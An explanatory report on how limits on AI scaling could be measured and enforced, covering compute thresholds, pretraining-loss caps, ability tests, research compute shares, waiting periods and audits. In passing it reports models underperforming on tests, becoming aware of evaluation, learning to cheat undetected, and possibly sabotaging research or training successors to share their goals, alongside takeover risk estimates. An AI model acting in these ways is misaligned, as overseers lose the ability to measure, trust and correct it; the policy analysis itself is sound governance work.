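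In Bostrom's basic model, never building superintelligence is the best choice only if disaster is almost certain and research hardly reduces the risk. If people value benefits 3% less for each year they have to wait, never building it becomes the best choice at a risk of 50%, but only if research doesn't reduce that risk at all. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that disaster is almost certain, so a very long ban follows from their premises. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and expects research to reduce it steadily may have reason to wait for years, but not forever.

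## How could a limit on scaling be measured and enforced?

Anyone who wants to slow AI development has to decide what to limit. The main candidates in late 2026 are training compute, pretraining loss, measured ability, and the computing power and models that companies use for research. Each leaves developers some way to keep improving their models.

| Limit on | Who could check it | Main way around it | What stays free |
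|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Anyone who can count chips and running time | Better methods, which need less compute | Research, longer answers |
| Pretraining loss | Auditors who can run the model on a common text | Making the model predict that text badly | Post-training, longer answers |
| Measured ability | Testers with access to unreleased models | Models that underperform on tests | All research below the threshold |
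| Share of compute used for research | Auditors inside the company | Calling research something else | New ideas that need little compute |
| Age of models used for research | Auditors who can see what the models do | Updates too small to count as new models | Research by people and older models |

### Training compute

Two laws already regulate AI models based on training compute, though neither caps it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. Developers of models above that threshold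 must publish information about each model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework.

The advantage of compute is that a developer knows it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule gives

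6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is 3% below the European line. Two trillion more tokens would have put the model above it. But the rule leaves out attention and post-training. A full count could easily exceed 10²⁵, so near the line the method of counting decides which rules apply.

The example also shows how better methods weaken a fixed threshold. GPT-4, at an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the European threshold and scores 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below it, at least by the simple count, and scores 149. If the compute needed for a given loss halves every eight months, as it did between 2012 and 2023, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. The uncertainty in that rate gives a range from 7 × 10²³ to 2 × 10²⁵. A government that wanted to hold ability constant would have to lower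 its threshold every year by an amount it could only estimate. The European Commission can at least adjust its threshold without a new law.

As training budgets grow, more models cross a given compute threshold, including ones that are no longer remarkable. California's threshold also misses some of the best models, since Anthropic says that most of its frontier Claude models used no more than 10²⁶ operations.

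*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China had largely assumed that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to longer reasoning at answer time. Counts of training operations leave out the computation used for that reasoning. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, would rather base pacing on loss than on compute, because much of the recent acceleration has come from using compute more efficiently.

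### Pachocki's limit on loss

Better pretraining methods do not weaken a limit on loss. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the limit is as strict as before.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would not cross a common limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and how to attack the safety arguments for them, by the time anyone first uses one. He expects current auditing methods to get worse in that range and models to become more aware of being tested or trained.

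Pachocki has since been blunter, telling MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point," according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). But he has not set the number, and several OpenAI employees stressed on the day he published the idea that it wasn't a specific proposal.

Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that he himself names. Among them, losses are hard to compare between companies, and a loss figure isn't tied to any test that would help people decide what to do about a model. For example, nobody can tell from a loss of 0.70 whether the model can hack into a bank. A limit on loss also ignores progress outside pretraining.

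The last difficulty is that nobody knows the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. If the floor for OpenAI's test code is 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes more than a third of the avoidable loss, but if the floor is 0.40, the same step removes only a sixth. So a limit of 0.70 could be close to the best that pretraining can do, or still fairly far from it.

Larsen and colleagues think a neutral third party could easily make a common test set. They also aren't very worried about the missing floor or the detachment from tests, because these problems only make it hard to decide when to start slowing down, and they believe developers should start now. This argument will persuade only people who already agree that slowing down is urgent. A company that wants evidence of danger before it stops won't get it from the loss alone.

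### Making losses comparable

Davidmanheim's objection about tokens matters more for a limit than for a chart, because a company could cross or avoid the limit by changing how text is split into tokens. Suppose a model's losses on all the tokens in a 1,000-byte file add up to 210. For simplicity, assume that the tokenizer doesn't change this total, since it depends only on the probability the model gives to the whole file.

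| Tokens in the file | Loss per token | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 250 | 0.84 | 0.21 |

If the limit is 0.70 per token, the developer with 350 short tokens has gone far past it, and the developer with 250 long ones has plenty of room. Yet their models predict the file equally well. The conversion is

loss per byte = loss per token × tokens / bytes

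and a limit of 0.21 per byte would treat all three the same. Ivanov used a measure of this kind, independent of the tokenizer, to compare open models.

The companies would still need a common test file that none of them had trained on. It would have to be large and varied, because otherwise a developer could make its model slightly worse at the kind of text in the file without making it worse at anything else.

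### How a developer could cheat on loss

Companies usually have a reason to make their models look better on tests, but a limit gives them a reason to make the models look worse, which is much easier. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, though it may be extremely capable otherwise.

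A milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose one symbol makes up 1% of the tokens in the test text, and a developer trains its model to give that symbol a probability of about one in 500 million. Each occurrence then adds about 20 to the total loss instead of, say, 0.7. The average loss rises by 0.19, so a model at 0.68 would appear to be at 0.87, about the level of GPT-4.5. The developer could have the model write a different symbol in its place and use ordinary software to restore the original.

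Auditors who can read the training code would probably notice this. Larsen and colleagues also suggest that auditors train the model a little further, to bring out any ability the developer has hidden. Cases are harder when a company has a legitimate reason for what it does. A model trained to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in blanked-out words, may do worse at plain next-token prediction. Xu and colleagues, for example, added a fill-in-the-blank task to get more out of scarce text.

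Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks it would be easy to raise a model's loss while barely harming the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that sabotaging a model's performance on a known dataset would be simple, but thinks most other plausible measures are easier to game.

Even if no one cheats, a model with lower loss than another can be less accurate. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that a more confident model has lower perplexity only if its accuracy has risen enough to justify the confidence. For example, on a test with two possible answers to each question, a cautious model that always gives the right answer a probability of 60% is never wrong and has a loss of 0.51. A bolder model that gives its choice a probability of 95% and is right 90% of the time has a loss of 0.35. A rule against models with a loss below 0.40 would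 forbid only the bolder model, although the cautious one is more accurate. This is a smaller worry for large models of similar design, whose loss tracks ability fairly well.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan shares the aim of preventing AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, but objects to basing a limit on loss. According to oaoage, he gives three reasons: loss doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, a company can change its measured loss by altering how it trains the model or formats the test, and a cap on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes him as saying that this "may be a more dangerous path".

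The last objection implies that a limit on loss could do harm even if everyone obeyed it, because companies might do more reinforcement learning instead. It has some support, since reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat undetected. But a lower pretraining loss also makes models harder to monitor through their reasoning, and a limit would slow that trend. Which effect is larger depends on how much extra reinforcement learning companies would do under a limit, which nobody has measured.

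A limit that leaves out post-training would also have a limited effect on progress. Ivanov calculates that capping loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if his results for open models carry over to closed ones. He adds that this might be the right amount of slowdown. Larsen and colleagues, who are less hopeful, find it plausible that post-training alone could already turn today's base models into an AI that matches the best human AI researchers. That AI could probably build still smarter ones despite the cap.

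They support the limit anyway, preferably as part of a larger scheme in which a third party judges compliance. The limit would provide some extra time, and developers could extend it to post-training later. Stein-Perlman thinks this kind of limit is fundamentally wrong, because companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, and a thief or a rival government could then steal all of them at once.

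Mowshowitz complained in November that Anthropic preferred ability tests but hadn't named a concrete alternative. Kaplan's reply partly answers him. oaoage reports that Kaplan wants to combine several measures: a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data on these with OpenAI and others. This combination covers much more of what people are worried about, but it is much harder to turn into a line that a company has plainly crossed or not crossed.

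### Ability thresholds

Some developers already base limits directly on a model's abilities. Their policies describe a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and list the safeguards a company must have before it trains or uses a model with that ability. OpenAI slowed Astra in August because of such a policy. This approach is appealing because the company stops only when there is a danger.

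Anthropic's policy shows how these promises can change. The 2023 version committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of that commitment in February 2026, arguing that a pause would achieve little if competitors carried on. By November it was holding back pretraining until it met a higher standard of alignment and security, though no competitor had agreed to do the same. Amodei describes the company's recent measures as first steps that it hopes to formalize. Until then, Anthropic can decide each time what the standard is and whether it has met it.

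Measurement is the weak point of a limit on models' abilities. If governments set a limit on the ECI, a new model's score would be uncertain by about two points either way. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is about seven weeks of progress, longer than Anthropic's six-week delay. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, so the error may well grow. Testing also requires at least a partly trained model, and by then the company has already spent much of the money and someone could steal the weights.

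A company subject to a threshold would also benefit if its models did badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests two checks. Auditors could train a model on AI research tasks to see whether its score jumps, and automated auditors could search the company's work for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

The same proposal describes a more ambitious system in which outside assessors estimate the risk that each company creates, and the government sets a maximum. Its example is a 1% risk per company per month of an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies, and assuming the risks are independent, the combined risk would reach 40% after 17 months. Its authors admit that this is "enormously high" (American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour), but they chose the figure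 because they put the risk of going at full speed at 75%, and doubt that the United States alone could get it much below 40% while staying ahead of China.

Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on risk would reward safer designs as well as slower work. But it would depend heavily on estimates that experts can't agree on. Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and a government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Lifland agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but would rather pace development by limiting research, where auditors have something to count.

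### Caps on research

The AI Futures Project's plan for research starts by setting how a company divides its chips. At least 70% would have to serve outside customers and at least 25% would have to go to safety research that the company publishes, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. For a complete pause, the government could raise the share for customers to 100%.

Much research improves both safety and ability, so a regulator would often be unable to tell which purpose a project serves. The proposal gets around this problem by requiring companies to publish the results. A company that must publish pays the full cost of any improvement in ability but shares the benefit with its competitors, so it has little reason to pass such work off as safety research. Some material would be exempt, such as code that reveals a model's design. The minimum for safety would start at 5% and rise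 once auditors saw that the arrangement worked.

The share for customers also has loopholes. A company could sell access to another firm, have that firm generate training data, and buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

A fixed percentage also allows more compute as the number of chips grows. The proposal assumes that the published safety work improves ability as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective limit is 10%. Suppose a company now uses half its chips to improve its models. The rule would cut that compute to a fifth of the present amount, but if the company's total computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the 10% will equal today's half after about 21 months. The company would still be far behind where it would have been without the limit, but regulators would have to keep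 tightening the limit to hold progress at a chosen speed.

A limit on work that improves AI abilities depends on how that work is defined. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set three tests for a definition: cutting the work it covers must slow progress, it must do so even if companies rename what they do, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to apply it. The simplest definition that passes counts everything an AI company does. They propose a narrower one so that companies can use the rest of their compute for safety, but they would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. They also exclude activities that take little compute, which keeps the rule workable but leaves researchers free to find better algorithms on paper or through very small experiments.

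### Waiting periods

Amodei's preferred speed limit applies to the use of AI models in AI research. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei prefers this to a ban on using AI in AI research because AI has helped with parts of that work for years, and a ban would be hard to define. A waiting period slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next.

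The AI Futures Project has proposed a stricter version, under which companies could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before the company's own researchers did. The rule would also delay the point at which any AI could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

A wait slows research more when progress is faster. If AI assistance doubles the speed of research every year, a team using a two-month-old model works about 11% slower than it would with the newest one. If the speed doubles every two months, the team works half as fast. This is a good property for a safety measure, because people who don't expect explosive progress can expect to lose little by agreeing to it.

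The AI Futures Project has estimated the resulting delays with a model of how AI might automate AI research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The table shows the estimated delay to each milestone.

| Waiting period | AI research fully automated | Nearly all white-collar work automated | Superintelligence |
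|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | 126 days |

By comparison, Lifland estimates the effect of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay at two to three days. That delay happens only once, while a waiting period applies to every new model.

None of these numbers deserves much confidence, though the ranking of the measures is more believable than the number of days. Lifland's numbers are medians of very wide ranges, and his estimates for 60 to 90 days generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock's results don't confirm his, because both come from the same model of how AI progress will accelerate.

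The delays are also far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Häggström, who considers Anthropic's 14 days absurdly short, imagines that six more generations of Claude could be enough to reach extreme ability. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, and the modelled delays are even shorter.

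A company could weaken the rule by releasing many small updates, none of which has "significantly greater capabilities" than the last. Fable 5.1 and 5.2 each scored nearly five points higher than the previous version, a gain equal to about four months of progress at the recent pace. The rule's effect would depend more on whether an update of that size starts a new wait than on whether the wait is 60 or 90 days.

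### Checking the companies

A limit on research can't be checked from outside, so most of these proposals rely on evaluators who work inside the companies. The evaluators at Anthropic are to verify safety practices, report incidents, and track figures on how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. OpenAI's essay of 30 November names no outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief.

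The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests that giving evaluators access is not enough. They also need to know that they have seen everything, because an auditor who tests one model's loss learns little if the company has a better model elsewhere.

Accounts of chip use could help auditors detect secret training runs. An H100 at 40% efficiency performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 7 million chip-hours. A company with 100,000 such chips has 72 million chip-hours a month. If auditors can account for all but 5% of them, they would notice a secret run done in one month, which would take nearly 10%. They could miss a run spread over four months, which would take only 2.4% of each month's chip-hours. Larger companies could hide more, and auditors would need more exact records to catch them. Protected whistleblowers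 can reveal some of what auditors miss, since a large training run needs many people. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with employees might even be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, if the penalties for cheating were harsh.

### Checking other countries

Rival governments are unlikely to give each other's inspectors the access an employee has, but they can more easily check for large amounts of hardware. A run of 10²⁷ operations needs around 107,000 H100s to finish within nine months, about the longest that makes economic sense. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, those chips would draw 150 megawatts. That much hardware is difficult to hide from satellites and from anyone tracking chip sales. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only about 1,100 chips and 1.5 megawatts, which would fit in an ordinary data center.

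A treaty could therefore enforce a high limit on compute much more easily than a low one. Enforcement also gets harder each year, because better methods make the training run that a treaty needs to prevent smaller and easier to hide. Counting chips doesn't show how they are being used, so inspectors would need a way to tell training from serving customers without seeing the other country's models or data, such as records from the chips themselves.

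Limits on loss are harder to verify between states. One government could supply a sealed test text and the other could report the result, but neither would know whether the model tested was the best one. Waiting periods and caps on research seem likely to slow progress most, but they would be the hardest to verify, because an inspector would have to watch what researchers and their AI agents do each day.

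The AI Futures Project argues that American rules would slow China somewhat even without a treaty, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. The rules would have this effect only if American companies can keep their unused discoveries secret. The White House has set up a hotline with China, but a government can learn about an accident in the other's laboratories this way only if the other chooses to call.
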